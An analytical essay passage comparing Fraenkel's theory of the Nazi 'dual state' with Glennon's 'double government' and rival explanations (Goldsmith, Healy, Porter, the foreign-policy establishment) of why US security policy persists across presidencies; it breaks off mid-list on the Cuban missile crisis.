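"Martial law provides the constitution of the Third Reich," Fraenkel wrote, and he called the emergency decree of 28 February 1933 that constitution's charter. President Paul von Hindenburg issued the decree the day after a fire at the Reichstag, the German parliament. It suspended basic rights until further notice, and its preamble said this was to defend against Communist violence. The existing constitution allowed a president to take emergency measures to restore order. In Fraenkel's view, the Nazis carried out a coup by using the decree to make this temporary power permanent. A law of March 1933 also let Hitler's cabinet legislate on its own, but the regime made hardly any laws about politics because it did not intend to be bound by them.

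Judges soon stopped limiting the decree to Communists. In November 1933 a Berlin court declared that all attacks on public order were "Communistic in a broader sense." Other courts found an indirect Communist danger in opposition to vaccination and in a pastor's letter to Sunday school parents that criticised Nazi sympathisers in the church. By September 1936 a court in Württemberg had abandoned the Communist pretext and held that the decree covered threats from any source. The case concerned a private child-care association that wanted to transfer its property to a Protestant charity. Local officials used the decree to block the transfer because they wanted the Nazi welfare organisation to have the property.

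Limits on police powers also disappeared. In January 1935 the Supreme Administrative Court of Prussia, the largest German state, held that the decree had not widened the ordinary powers of the police. In May another high court in Berlin ruled that the decree had removed every restraint that stood in the way of its aims, and that nobody could appeal on the ground that a measure was unnecessary.

That left judicial review, the power of a court to decide whether an official act is lawful. In October 1934 the Supreme Administrative Court claimed the right to review measures by the political police. In May 1935 it stopped reviewing the Gestapo's own acts, though it would still review ordinary police who acted for the Gestapo. A statute of 10 February 1936 then exempted Gestapo matters from the administrative courts. Five weeks later the court had to rule on the case of a missionary whom a district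 magistrate had expelled from the area.

Under ordinary law the police could not expel him, as the court had recently held when it ruled for a group of Roma whom officials had tried to expel from another district. The magistrate did not belong to the Gestapo. But a printer's error in the new statute had changed "and" to "in", and the court read the exemption as covering any order "in" the Gestapo's field, whoever gave it. It decided that the expulsion concerned the security of the state and refused to review it.

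Even without the printer's error that Fraenkel said was used to abolish the last vestige of the rule of law in Germany, the court would probably have found another reason to do so. It had been retreating for a year, and the main Nazi newspaper had attacked it as reactionary earlier that month. More importantly, the missionary could not win as the Roma could, because officials had classed only his case as political. This distinction did not protect Roma for long, and the regime later murdered enormous numbers of them.

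The prerogative state's most important power was the power to classify cases. Under a procedure called *Konflikt*, the government could move a claim for damages against the state from the civil courts to the Supreme Administrative Court, which refused to review the Gestapo. A claimant who might have won under ordinary law lost if the government invoked *Konflikt* in a case about the Gestapo. The government could therefore decide whether any law applied in these cases, even though it was a party to the lawsuit.

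Almost anything could count as political. A Jewish attorney who had emigrated after 1933 applied for his birth certificate, which the law required the registrar to issue on request. The registrar asked the Gestapo, which forbade it. A municipal court ordered him to issue it anyway, but a district court reversed the order, and in November 1936 Germany's highest ordinary court upheld the reversal. It held that the registrar had to obey the Gestapo and that no court could ask whether withholding the certificate made anyone safer. The judges were also giving up control of an official whom the statute had placed under the courts' supervision.

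Fraenkel concluded that a matter was political if the political authorities said it was. Most daily business stayed under ordinary law, as long as no official with enough power objected. Judges could do nothing when the police confiscated a papal encyclical, for example, but they could hear a complaint about the seizure of six dream books and two sets of fortune-telling cards.

Werner Best, the Gestapo's legal adviser, was open about this. He wrote that if the courts kept granting pedlars' licences to Jews, the Gestapo would confiscate the licences, and that it "always has the last word in such matters." Fraenkel's friend Martin Gauger, a church lawyer, explained the theory of the dual state to Best, who later published a similar argument. Fraenkel took this as a macabre confirmation of his theory. Best may only have been repeating Gauger, but he evidently did not object to the description.

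### Why ordinary law survived for business

The Nazi regime could override any rule, yet it kept many of them. To explain this, Fraenkel drew on the sociologist Max Weber, who had argued that capitalism needs predictable law because businesses have to calculate costs and profits in advance. A manufacturer who borrows money to build an arms factory, for example, needs to know that his suppliers must deliver what they promised, that the lender cannot demand early repayment, and that nobody will hand the factory to a competitor. If these things depended on an official's mood, he could not work out whether the factory would make a profit, and the government would get fewer weapons.

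The regime therefore let judges keep protecting contracts, property and fair competition. Fraenkel thought that German capitalism needed a state that could act arbitrarily in politics but gave the economy predictable law. Business owners benefited from both, since the government enforced their contracts and had destroyed the trade unions.

Guradze (1942), in *Review of “The Dual State”*, notes that Jewish business owners kept some legal protection only while the regime allowed them a place in the economy. The highest court had already called Jews "legally dead" in 1936. Other Germans could count on the law only if the authorities regarded them as "constructive forces", which they decided case by case.

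Guradze doubted that capitalism explained the pattern. He thought revolutions normally damage laws on personal liberty before commercial law, because civil law is more complicated. A commission was already working on a new Nazi civil code. If he was right, business law survived partly because the government had not yet got round to changing it.

Franz Neumann, Fraenkel's friend and former law partner, made a more radical objection, which the political theorist William Scheuerman describes in Verfassungsblog's *Trump 2.0 as ‘Dual State’?* (2025). Neumann agreed that general laws had suited an economy of many competing firms of similar size. But he argued that once a few giant companies dominated, they often preferred decrees written for them individually. He thought the Nazis had destroyed the rule of law even in ordinary commerce, and that big business had managed well without it.

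Some of Fraenkel's own cases support Neumann. A Bavarian court let the police remove a man from the committee of a taxi drivers' association, and said the same would apply to a commercial company. A business owner who knew of that ruling could not have felt that the law protected his firm. He may have relied instead on officials' habit of leaving useful businesses alone, which would have let him make plans but given him no rights.

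Fraenkel also made an argument that does not depend on capitalism, which is that a government cannot control 80 million people without definite rules because its officials have no time to decide every rent dispute and traffic accident individually. This better explains why so much routine law survived, but it does not explain why employers kept so many more rights than workers did. On that question, Fraenkel's account of what business wanted is more convincing than Guradze's point about complexity.

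### Comparing the two theories

The two theories differ on who rules, why others obey and what an election could change.

| | Glennon's double government | Fraenkel's dual state |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the power | Several hundred unelected managers of the security agencies | A dictator, with his police and party |
| What the public believes | Elected leaders make security policy | The leader rules, and the state obeys its own laws |
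| Why others defer | Officials have expertise, secrets and a good reputation | Rulers claim a permanent emergency and can use force |
| What happens to law | It stays in force, but the institutions that should apply it defer | It stops wherever rulers call a matter political |
| After a change of leader | Policy stays much the same | Policy can change as soon as the new leader wishes |

The Nazi regime also had something to hide. In 1938 the highest court upheld the conviction of a pastor who had prayed aloud for people in prison, including, by name, a social worker whom the police were still holding "although the court had decided in her favor." The judges thought that this might lead his congregation to believe, correctly, that the state was acting arbitrarily. "The Dual State lives by veiling its true nature," Fraenkel wrote. Everybody knew that Hitler governed, but the court wanted to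 hide how little its own decisions could restrain his police.

Deference to experts, unlike deference to political authority, depends at least in principle on the experts being right, so a president or judge who discovers that an agency has exaggerated a threat has a reason to stop trusting it. The German courts refused to consider whether the Gestapo was right. One labour court held that only the party's district leaders could assess a person's political character, so an employee they had called unreliable could not win his job back by proving them wrong.

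The legal difference between the dual state and double government can be harder to see in cases of military detention. Glennon calls judicial review of American security policy "negligible", and one of his examples resembles Fraenkel's lawless zone. The Obama administration told a federal judge that military detainees in Afghanistan had no legal right to challenge their imprisonment. In 2013 the United States was holding 67 non-Afghan prisoners at Bagram air base and had formally tried none of them. Military review boards had cleared many for release, but the authorities never freed most of those.

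But American judges could still reject the government's arguments, and sometimes did. The Obama administration argued that police could attach a GPS tracker to a suspect's car without a warrant, and in 2012 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the government. This is closer to judges applying the law too timidly than to police suspending it. The law was weaker in the dual state by March 1936, when Prussia's highest administrative court accepted that it could not question even an illegal expulsion if the authorities called it a security matter.

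Fraenkel's book covers only one dictator, so we have to infer what his theory predicts about a change of leader. A new ruler would inherit the power to exempt cases from the law and could use it against different people. Detention without trial, for example, might continue with an entirely new set of detainees. In Glennon's account, a new president would find the same programmes aimed at the same targets and would have trouble changing either. To test one theory against the other, it therefore helps to ask separately which powers survive an election and how the new leader uses them. A change of targets would count against Glennon even if every emergency power stayed in place.

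Glennon worried much less about a sudden strongman than about power slowly accumulating out of public view. Fraenkel's cases make that contrast less sharp. Hindenburg signed the decree in a day, but the Prussian courts took about three years to stop reviewing the political police, and most of their rulings went only a little further than the one before.

The Nazis did not have to invent all of this. Judges in the Weimar Republic had already held that no court could ask whether an emergency measure was necessary, and their deference became far more dangerous when Hitler took office. An American president with similar ambitions could exploit habits of deference formed under more cautious leaders. The slow drift Glennon describes could then help a strongman, though neither Glennon nor Fraenkel provides evidence that it usually ends in dictatorship.

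### The dual state in democracies

Later writers applied the idea to democracies, and some changed its meaning considerably. In the 1950s the political scientist Hans Morgenthau used it to describe the US State Department during the loyalty investigations of the McCarthy era. He saw a regular hierarchy that formally made decisions alongside a security hierarchy that could in effect veto them. Ola Tunander, a peace researcher in Oslo, later extended the idea to Western security services that could secretly limit what elected governments did.

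Both writers moved the unchecked power from an open ruler to security officials behind the scenes. This brings the dual state close to double government but loses much of what was distinctive in Fraenkel's idea. A security service that can block a minister's decision is a different problem from a minister who can tell the police to ignore a court. Strengthening the minister would help with the first problem but make the second worse.

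Judith Shklar, a liberal political theorist who admired Fraenkel's book, stayed closer to the original. According to Verfassungsblog, she suggested that it was a starting point for understanding American law until the Civil War, "and in some ways thereafter," because of the country's treatment of Black people. She thought South Africa under apartheid was a dual state too. She put more weight on who people are than on whether their case is political, but some Germans also lost the protection of the law because of their race.

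In 2025 the law professor Aziz Huq applied the theory to Donald Trump's second term in an article for *The Atlantic*. According to the extract in beSpacific's *America Is Watching the Rise of a Dual State* (2025), a dictatorship can leave the ordinary legal system standing and build a lawless zone beside it. Officials can pull a person out of the ordinary system on any day, and the lawless zone grows over time. Huq argued that Trump was trying to "cleave off a domain in which the law does not apply," while business leaders could still expect the courts to handle their ordinary disputes.

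Like Fraenkel, Huq emphasizes the ruler. In his account, the president has too much control over the security agencies, some of whose officials he has dismissed, whereas Glennon complains that presidents have too little. The closest parallel with *Konflikt* is the administration's attempt to decide which cases judges may hear. In March 2025 the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, declared that federal courts had no jurisdiction over the president's conduct of foreign affairs. The administration also claimed that it could deny basic legal protections to immigrants whom the president called terrorists. But a government does not gain such a power just by claiming it. The German government had it because the highest courts agreed.

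Scheuerman, writing in Verfassungsblog, accepts that Trump's attack on the rule of law is serious and even unprecedented, and he sees much value in using Fraenkel to understand it. But he doubts that the theory identifies what is new. American presidents have long had wide discretion over foreign affairs and immigration, and most semi-authoritarian governments could be called dual states. A label that broad cannot explain much about any one government. This is a fair objection to using "dual state" as a diagnosis, but one can still ask Fraenkel's narrower question of who decides when the law applies.

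Scheuerman also doubts that Trump has left business alone. Trump used emergency statutes from the 1970s to impose tariffs, then repeatedly changed them, so importers could not predict what they would owe. Many chief executives tried to win his favour to benefit their own firms. Scheuerman thinks this may prove Neumann right, because large companies with good connections might prosper without predictable law.

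The tariffs have since become better evidence for Huq. The Forward reports that the Supreme Court struck them down, overruling the president on something he had called an emergency. But the case concerned commerce, where Fraenkel would expect ordinary law to last longest, and it doesn't show how well the courts can protect an immigrant in detention. Scheuerman says the administration has sometimes blatantly ignored judges, while The Forward's article credits the courts with slowing it down.

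The same article stretches Fraenkel's meaning when it lists Trump's pardon of some 1,500 people over the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. The pardon may have been a bad use of power, but the Constitution gives the president that power, and Fraenkel was describing officials who could override the law. The article also mentions Republican congressman Thomas Massie's complaint that Congress had not authorised Trump's air assault on Iran. That is closer to Fraenkel's subject, but Obama had also fought in Libya without the approval of Congress. Glennon would count such wars as a policy that survives elections, while a reader of Fraenkel could count them as a sign that presidents of both parties act outside the law.

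## The case that continuity comes from expertise, law and elections

A policy can survive an election without anyone taking power from elected leaders. Secret briefings, the law and fear of the voters could each lead a new president to keep it.

Glennon sorts such explanations into models in his book, as Gene Healy describes in Reason's *National Security State*. In the "rational actor model", the government adopts the policies that the threats require. In the "government politics model", policy depends on the president's character and the political pressures on him. Glennon prefers the "organizational behavior model", in which the managers of the security agencies keep their own programmes going.

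All three models predict that Obama's policies would look much like Bush's, so distinguishing between them requires evidence about when policies changed, who wanted them changed, and what happened after the danger passed or the officials left.

### Goldsmith on what Obama inherited

In the spring of 2009, former vice-president Dick Cheney accused Obama of dismantling the policies that had protected the country since 2001. In response, the law professor Jack Goldsmith (2009) compared the two administrations on eleven policies in *The Cheney Fallacy*. He found that Obama had copied most of Bush's programme, expanded some of it and narrowed only a little.

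Military detention was a typical case of continuity between Bush and Obama. Bush's lawyers had claimed the power to hold people who "support" al Qaeda and its allies. Obama's lawyers claimed the power to hold people who "substantially support" them. A federal judge, Reggie Walton, described the new administration's refinements as "of a minimal if not ephemeral character". Obama also suspended military trials for 120 days when he took office, then announced in May that he would revive them. The new rules excluded evidence obtained by coercion and gave defendants more choice of lawyer, but military judges under Bush could already exclude coerced evidence.

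Goldsmith offers four reasons for the similarity, the first being that Bush's policies changed during his presidency. Between 2001 and 2003 the Bush administration claimed that the president could act largely alone. The Supreme Court later rejected its early position on habeas corpus, the right to have a judge review one's imprisonment, and held that part of the Geneva Conventions applied to the conflict with al Qaeda. Congress altered and then approved military detention, military trials and surveillance. By 2007 the administration had shortened the list of interrogation methods the CIA could use. Goldsmith (2010), in *David Cole on Obama v. Bush*, adds that the secret prisons were empty by the end of Bush's presidency and that Congress and the courts had by then "largely blessed" the altered programme.

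Obama's policies therefore differed much more from Bush's in 2002 than from Bush's in 2008. Most of the change took place under Bush, between elections. Goldsmith (2011), in *How Dick Cheney Reined in Presidential Power*, says that Obama inherited the results of a "four-year pushback" against Cheney's policies by the courts, Congress and the rest of the Bush administration. If he is right, looking for change only on inauguration day makes policy seem more rigid than it is.

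Glennon tells one part of this story differently. In March 2004 the Attorney General, John Ashcroft, refused to renew part of an NSA surveillance programme, reportedly the collection of data about internet use, because the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, then headed by Goldsmith, now considered it illegal. Bush withdrew his approval, but government lawyers and NSA officials immediately began looking for another legal basis. In July the chief judge of the secret surveillance court signed an order that, according to the NSA's inspector general, gave the agency essentially the same authority as before.

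Each of them can find support in this. The lawyers stopped a programme that the president had approved, which would be hard to explain if the bureaucracy always got its way. But four months later the NSA was collecting the data again. Goldsmith would probably reply that the problem had been the missing legal basis. That is a reasonable answer to someone who objected to presidents acting alone, but it would not satisfy a voter who objected to the collection itself.

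His second reason is that some of Bush's policies were hard to undo. Obama would not have had to work out how to close the Guantánamo prison if Bush had never put detainees there. Prosecutors could have tried some suspects in ordinary courts more easily if interrogators had not coerced information out of them, though Goldsmith notes that without the coercion the government might not have caught them all. Neither problem depended on officials resisting the president, who had to deal with the prisoners even if he disagreed with the original decision.

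The third reason is that many of the policies predated Bush's presidency. Wartime presidents had always claimed the power to detain enemy forces without trial. Rendition, in which American agents seize a suspect in one country and take him to another, began under Clinton if not earlier, and so did targeted killing. Goldsmith thinks it would have been surprising if Obama had given up powers that presidents of both parties had claimed. This explanation attributes the interest in keeping those powers to the presidency, whereas Glennon attributes it mostly to the agencies.

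These three reasons explain why Obama could keep Bush's policies, but not fully why he wanted to. A law that permits military detention does not require a president to detain anyone. The law also can't explain why Obama ordered so many more drone strikes than Bush, because it had not changed in a way that called for them. To explain that, Goldsmith needs his fourth reason, that being responsible for the country's safety changes a president.

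### Whether briefings inform a president or capture him

As a candidate, Obama could criticise a policy without answering for the consequences of ending it. As president, he read the same threat reports Bush had read and knew the public would blame him if terrorists attacked. Goldsmith quotes John F. Kennedy, who said after nearly two years in office that it was much easier to make speeches than to make the final judgement.

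Glennon cites David Rothkopf's history of the National Security Council, according to which Kennedy realised after the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961, that he was "hostage to the information and analysis" his agencies gave him. A president who becomes more cautious after reading his agencies' reports may be responding to real dangers or to what the agencies wanted him to believe.

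Some officials did try to influence Obama in this way. Reason cites a book by the journalist James Mann describing how Michael Hayden, then head of the CIA, and other senior intelligence officials set out to scare the incoming administration into leaving their work alone. They privately called this the "Aw, Shit! Campaign".

Goldsmith's supporters answer that officials who want to frighten a president may still be telling him the truth, just as a doctor may describe lung cancer in detail to persuade a patient to stop smoking. They also argue that the campaign had limited success. Obama closed the CIA's secret prisons and restricted its interrogators to methods in the military's field manual, even though the CIA's director, Leon Panetta, supported tougher methods in some circumstances.

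Hayden's earlier career fits the rational actor model less well. According to Glennon, he proposed wider surveillance in a report to the incoming Bush administration while running the NSA, months before the attacks of September 2001. After the attacks he quickly sought approval for a programme to monitor people inside the United States. The attacks made approval much easier to get, but the agency already wanted more collection. Al Qaeda was also a real threat before September 2001, so Hayden could have been ambitious and also have foreseen the danger.

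Goldsmith's essay gives another reason to doubt that briefings teach presidents something. He says that Obama, like Bush, faced a "paucity of truly useful information about the enemy". If so, Obama mainly gained a long list of alarming possibilities when he took office, along with responsibility for all of them. That could easily make a sensible person more cautious, but it is not the same as discovering that Bush had been right.

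The law professor David Cole thought the two presidents differed more than this. He argued that Bush had accepted legal limits only after losing in the courts, in Congress and in public opinion, while Obama accepted them willingly. Goldsmith was prepared to believe that, but he thought Obama had accepted just as grudgingly how much political and legal support aggressive tactics had. He concluded that "structural forces" had led two very different men to adopt much the same policies.

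Glennon could have written that sentence, since both scholars think that the president's personality matters less than the public believes and that Obama kept most of what he inherited. But the forces Goldsmith describes include judges and legislators who changed the programme before they approved it, and he thinks the result was good. He expected Obama's careful language and respect for procedure to make the core of Bush's approach acceptable for years, which is close to what Glennon fears when he writes about a façade.

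### A defence of the foreign policy establishment

While Goldsmith writes about presidents and the law, Brands, Feaver and Inboden (2020), three scholars who have also served in government, defend the people who advise presidents. Ben Rhodes, an Obama aide, had mocked this group as "the Blob", meaning the officials, former officials, academics and think-tank analysts who dominate discussion of American foreign policy. This group is wider than Glennon's network, since many of its members have no government job.

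Brands and his co-authors argue that the foreign policy establishment, or "the Blob", is more open-minded and accountable than its critics admit, and they describe it as a "storehouse of accumulated professional wisdom". They reject the charges that it is a closed group, that it shuts out other ideas and that it has produced three decades of failure. In their view, policies last because experienced people have seen the alternatives fail, and a new president is sensible to listen to them.

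Their evidence is the period since the Cold War. According to Democracy Digest's summary of their essay, they contrast this record with the political scientist John Mearsheimer's 1990 forecast that major crises and even wars would become more likely. They concede disappointments "and even disasters", but argue that American engagement kept the world on a generally good course and prevented a return to the tyranny, depression and war of earlier periods.

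This is a fair reply to anyone who says nothing went right, but it is harder to show that American engagement deserves the credit. After 1989 the United States was far stronger than any rival and might have done well with several strategies. We can't infer from one critic's failed prediction how the world would have turned out if Washington had taken his advice.

Even if the policies were proved completely right, that would not explain why presidents kept them. A president can follow good advice because he recognises that it is good, or because nobody offers him an alternative. The argument made by Brands and his co-authors requires the first explanation to be true. Glennon, writing six years earlier, described officials who learn to disagree only on minor points, which is a reason to suspect the second.

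Critics answered the essay quickly. Responsible Statecraft's *'The Blob' strikes back, and misses* (2020) objects that it treats any challenge to the establishment as hostility to expertise in general. The American Conservative's *The 'Blob' Strikes Back* accuses the three of the same inability to admit error that critics see in the establishment. That seems too harsh, since the three do admit disasters. A better test of whether the establishment learns would be whether people who were badly wrong about a war lost influence and people who were right gained it.

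Emma Ashford, a foreign policy researcher then at the Cato Institute, accepts that the country needs experts but says that the Blob has a narrow set of views about America's role in the world. She warns that if people treat expertise and "hawkish liberal interventionism" as the same thing, the only alternative is "Trumpian incompetence". She proposes replacing the Blob with a better group of experts. Hers is the most persuasive of the replies, because knowing how to supply an army abroad or negotiate with an ally does not settle whether the country should have the army there or the alliance.

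The defence also conflicts with Glennon on a factual question, how much control presidents have. Brands and his co-authors blame the Trump administration's blunders, including its response to the coronavirus pandemic, on its rejection of the establishment's experience. If a president can reject the experts and do a lot of damage as a result, he has more control than Glennon thinks. *Review of Michael J. Glennon, National Security and Double Government*, a short notice from the University of Virginia's law school, similarly calls Glennon's theory "only partly correct" because Obama's White House led changes in policy towards Iran, Israel and Cuba.

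### Presidents who fear the voters

In the electoral explanation, a president keeps the policies he inherited because voters punish him much more for an attack than for excessive security. This explanation does not depend on his advisers being wise or stubborn. Reason quotes James Jones, Obama's first national security adviser, asking who would want to be "the guy that says we don't need [these powers] anymore" if an attack came three weeks later.

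Suppose that ending a surveillance programme would certainly gain a president one point in the polls, but that the decision would cost him an extra 20 points if an attack followed. A president thinking only of his own future should keep the programme whenever he thinks the chance of an attack is above one in 20, even if no official has exaggerated anything. Whether the programme works does not affect his calculation, because voters will not know whether it would have prevented the attack.

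On 25 December 2009 a man tried to blow up an airliner with explosives in his underwear. The bomb failed, but the political reaction was severe. According to Daniel Klaidman's book on Obama's counterterrorism policy, quoted in Reason, Obama saw how much attention the failed attack had absorbed and realised that a successful one would devastate his presidency. Healy thinks the shock influenced much that followed, including body scanners at airports, more drone strikes and the killing of an American citizen.

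This evidence concerns what a president believed about voters, and he could have been mistaken. Fear of voters could still explain his choices, since he acted on what he believed. But whether the result was democratic depends heavily on whether he was right. If the public would have forgiven him, the country got policies that neither he nor the voters particularly wanted.

Glennon accepts that "explanations overlap", but he doubts that public opinion is independent enough to serve as a check. He cites surveys in which a third of Americans believed in 2007 that Saddam Hussein had been personally involved in the attacks of September 2001, and 71 per cent thought in 2010 that Iran already had nuclear weapons. Voters with such mistaken beliefs may well punish a president for the wrong decision.

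But elected politicians and television stations also spread fears, so the public's mistakes need not come from the agencies. Healy gives the example of Obama's war against the Islamic State. American air strikes began in Iraq in August 2014 and spread to Syria in September, after the group had beheaded American hostages. Some senior military figures, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, appeared reluctant. Healy thinks Obama bombed the group because the public wanted him to do something.

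Healy also scored four of Obama's decisions about war by whether officials got what they wanted, and found that they did about half the time. They got the extra troops for Afghanistan and the drone strikes they wanted, but they generally opposed the war in Libya, and some opposed the fourth decision. Four cases that one reviewer chose and scored himself cannot establish how often officials prevail, but they suggest that the agencies have less control over whether a war begins than over what happens to a programme they already run.

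Comparing presidents' first and second terms would help to separate fear of voters from the other explanations. If that fear explains continuity, a president should be more willing to give up powers in his second term, when he cannot run again. In May 2013, a few months into his second term, Obama said that the country needed discipline to avoid unnecessary wars and "unbound powers" for presidents. This is weak support, because giving a speech is easier than ending a programme, and a second-term president still cares about his party and his reputation.

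The other comparison is between presidents in office and the same people after they leave. A former president still knows what was in the secret reports, but nobody will blame him for the next attack. He should keep defending the policies if the reports convinced him, but may begin to doubt them if he was mainly worried about blame.

### Porter and the habit of primacy

Patrick Porter's *Why U.S. Grand Strategy has not Changed* (2018) takes a position between Glennon and the establishment's defenders. Porter agrees with Glennon that an unelected group keeps policy stable. But he thinks it does this mainly through shared habits of thought, which its members learned so long ago that they hardly notice them. Many elected politicians have the same habits.

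His subject is grand strategy, the way a state uses its power and commitments to keep itself safe over many years. He calls the American version "primacy". Belfer Center's *How the U.S. Foreign Policy Establishment Constrains American Grand Strategy*, Porter's own summary of the study, lists four parts:

1. Keep much stronger armed forces than any rival.
2. Reassure allies, and contain them too.
3. Stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons.
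4. Keep the world economy open on American terms.

Porter thinks officials argue about how to do these things but almost never about whether to. For example, they might disagree over sanctions or an invasion while agreeing that a hostile country must not have nuclear weapons.

To test this, he looked at two presidents who promised change at moments when it should have been unusually easy. Bill Clinton took office in 1993, just after the Soviet Union's collapse had removed the main reason for America's alliances and huge armed forces, so he should have changed strategy if it simply followed threats. Donald Trump took office in 2017 after calling NATO, the Western military alliance, obsolete and threatening to tolerate the spread of nuclear weapons, so strategy should have changed under him if it followed elections.

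Porter finds that neither did, at least not in the fundamentals. Clinton kept NATO and decided to enlarge it after what Porter calls "only a perfunctory debate". His administration used force more often than most since Truman's and maintained more military power than the country needed to deter attacks or defend itself. Porter thinks Clinton was more interested in domestic policy and privately doubted that grand strategy was possible, so the established ideas continued to guide policy.

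Trump's first months were similar. In a 2017 article for The National Interest, *Even Donald Trump Can't Defeat the Blob*, Porter wrote that Trump increased a fund for reassuring European allies by 40 per cent, sent 4,000 troops to Afghanistan and kept the sanctions on Russia. But Porter accepted that Trump's break with the past looked genuine on trade.

Staffing was part of the reason. A president who wants change can appoint experienced people, who mostly believe in American primacy, or outsiders, who may not know how to do the job. If he mixes the two, they may work against each other. Trump's adviser Steve Bannon complained that if you excluded Trump's Republican opponents and the supporters of recent wars, "it's not a deep bench."

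Habit also keeps bad news from changing the strategy. Porter says that officials saw the attacks of September 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008 as reasons for more American dominance. Someone who believes that dominance keeps the country safe will credit it for a quiet year and blame a disaster on too little of it. Only a very large event could then persuade them that the strategy has failed.

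He therefore thinks that change needs a shock severe enough to discredit the strategy and a president determined enough to accept the political damage. His example is Britain's retreat from empire after the Second World War. The war had left the country short of money, colonies were resisting its rule, and the Suez crisis of 1956 showed that the United States could force it to back down. Successive British governments gave up the empire and described this as an achievement.

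Trump fits the idea of habit less well than Clinton does. In *Crisis and Conviction* (War on the Rocks, 2018), Porter says Trump had not come to believe in primacy and still wanted to bring troops home from Afghanistan, South Korea and Syria. "You guys want me to send troops everywhere," Trump told his defense secretary, James Mattis, who replied that Trump had no choice. Porter also mentions pressure from Congress, the Cabinet, the CIA and allied governments. Habit can explain Mattis's answer, but not why Trump went along with a policy he did not believe in. To explain that, Porter needs either the kind of political pressure that Glennon describes or the kind that Goldsmith and Healy describe.

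The condition that a president be "determined" also needs a definition. Porter says that Trump failed to change grand strategy because he was not determined enough, but nearly any failed attempt could be explained that way. Researchers would have to measure determination before knowing the result, perhaps by asking whether the president appointed outsiders, spent time on the issue or accepted a fight with his own party.

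Primacy is also a broad enough category to hide large changes. The armed forces shrank in the 1990s, and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were enormous departures from what came before, yet Porter can count all of this as the same strategy. *From the Obama Doctrine to America First* covers much the same period but argues that the Washington consensus on grand strategy eroded from Obama to Trump. Both can be true if politicians kept following the strategy for a time after they stopped agreeing on it. Porter's evidence is about troops, money and alliances, which usually change more slowly than opinions.

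### What expertise means when results are secret

Weather forecasters improve partly because they find out the next day whether it rained. Security officials seldom get such clear feedback. When no attack happens, a security programme may have prevented one, or nobody may have been planning one, so experience can make officials more confident without making them more accurate.

National security officials get clear feedback on some of their skills. A technician knows whether an intercept worked, and a diplomat knows whether the other side signed. It is much harder to know whether collecting everyone's telephone records makes the country safer, which is the question a president has to answer. An official can be excellent at intercepting communications or negotiating agreements without having had useful practice at judging whether a policy works.

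Newspapers revealed the telephone records programme in 2013, which allowed a rare public test of officials' claims about it. Officials had said it was the primary tool in stopping dozens of plots. Glennon notes that a senior NSA official then conceded it had stopped only one. A president relying on the original claim would have had good reason to keep the programme. Stopping one plot might still justify it if the plot was serious enough, but that is a very different argument from the one officials had made.

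Brands and his co-authors make a stronger case about alliances and wars, whose results everyone can eventually see. Outsiders could check whether Germany rearmed or whether Iraq had the weapons officials said it had, and could hold the experts to account. Presidents depend on experts most in secret work, but the case for deferring to them is weakest there, because outsiders cannot check a covert programme until somebody leaks it or the government releases the files.

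Expertise is still possible under secrecy, though. An agency could write down in advance what it expects a programme to achieve, and a separate group with access to the files could later compare the forecast with the result. Porter's proposals go some way towards this. As the Belfer Center describes his plan, officials would argue against existing strategy in a formal process, and a Pentagon office would write a rival "shadow" strategy and test both against imagined crises. These reforms would invite others to prove policymakers and the Blob wrong, and Porter admits that only those two groups could adopt them.

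### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ most clearly in their predictions about events that have not already been interpreted to fit one of them. Programmes that outlast the threat they were built for count against the rational actor model and in favour of Glennon or Porter. Clinton's presidency is evidence of this kind, at least for grand strategy. Nearly everyone expects continuity when people with similar views replace departing officials, so bringing in outsiders is a better test. Porter would expect their new habits to bring new policies, while Glennon's argument about incentives implies that they would soon behave like the people they replaced.

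The table applies each explanation to three situations. Porter states most of his predictions himself, but the predictions for the other explanations largely follow from what their proponents say about Obama, Trump and the agencies.

| Explanation | A determined president arrives | The threat fades | Officials are replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glennon: the agencies' incentives | He usually loses if the agencies are united against him | Programmes stay, because officials gain nothing by ending them | Little changes, because newcomers face the same incentives |
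| Goldsmith: law and responsibility | He changes details and keeps most of what Congress and the courts have approved | Congress and the courts set tighter limits | Little changes, because the law and the president's responsibility stay the same |
| Brands and colleagues: tested knowledge | He can overrule the experts, but policy gets worse | Experts debate the change and revise their advice | Experienced successors keep what works, and amateurs make costly mistakes |
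| Healy: fear of voters | He keeps a policy if ending it could cost him more votes than it wins | He cuts programmes once he no longer fears blame for an attack | Little changes, because the voters are the same |
| Porter: habit | He succeeds only if a severe shock has also discredited the old strategy | Strategy stays the same, as it did under Clinton | Little changes unless the newcomers come from outside the establishment |

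## Whether presidents who want a different security policy can get it

Political scientists were debating how much presidents control their officials long before Glennon compared Obama with Bush. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, Graham Allison argued that much of what a government does comes from bargaining among officials and the routines of large organisations, so the result may be one that nobody chose. In *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972), Stephen Krasner replied that the president chooses most of the bargainers and sets the rules they bargain under.

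### Allison's bargainers and Krasner's president

Allison explained the missile crisis three times, using a different model each time. In the first, the government acts like one sensible person weighing options. In the second, government organisations mostly do what they have already practised. In the third, the outcome results from bargaining among officials who each want something different. Glennon's three models have almost the same names, and the one he favours, the organisational behaviour model, is a version of Allison's second. The historian Barton Bernstein argues in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the 1999 edition of Allison's book still fails to explain the crisis.

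In the bargaining model, an official's job largely determines his opinions. An admiral will usually want more ships, for example. Krasner pointed out that this often isn't true of the most important officials. During the Cuban missile crisis the military wanted to use force, but Defense Secretary Robert McNamara at first wanted diplomacy. In 1966 and 1967 McNamara argued for negotiating over Vietnam, while the secretary of state defended the military's position.

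Krasner also argued that the bargainers are not independent of the president. He appoints the heads of the agencies and can dismiss them. He chooses whose advice he hears, as John F. Kennedy did when he relied on his brother Robert, whose job did not entitle him to a role in the Cuban missile crisis. He influences budgets, and he can give a task to a different agency or create a new one. An agency head who wants money and influence therefore has good reason to please him.

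Krasner called the bureaucratic view "misleading, dangerous, and compelling." He thought it dangerous because voters cannot sensibly punish a president for something he did not control, and compelling partly because it gives presidents an excuse. Glennon worries about the same loss of responsibility but blames the officials rather than the theory. Neither concern is evidence of who made a particular decision.

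The missile crisis should be an easy case for Krasner, because Kennedy spent nearly all his time on it. His advisers considered six responses to the Soviet missiles in Cuba:

1. Do nothing.
2. Apply diplomatic pressure.
3. Approach Fidel Castro secretly.
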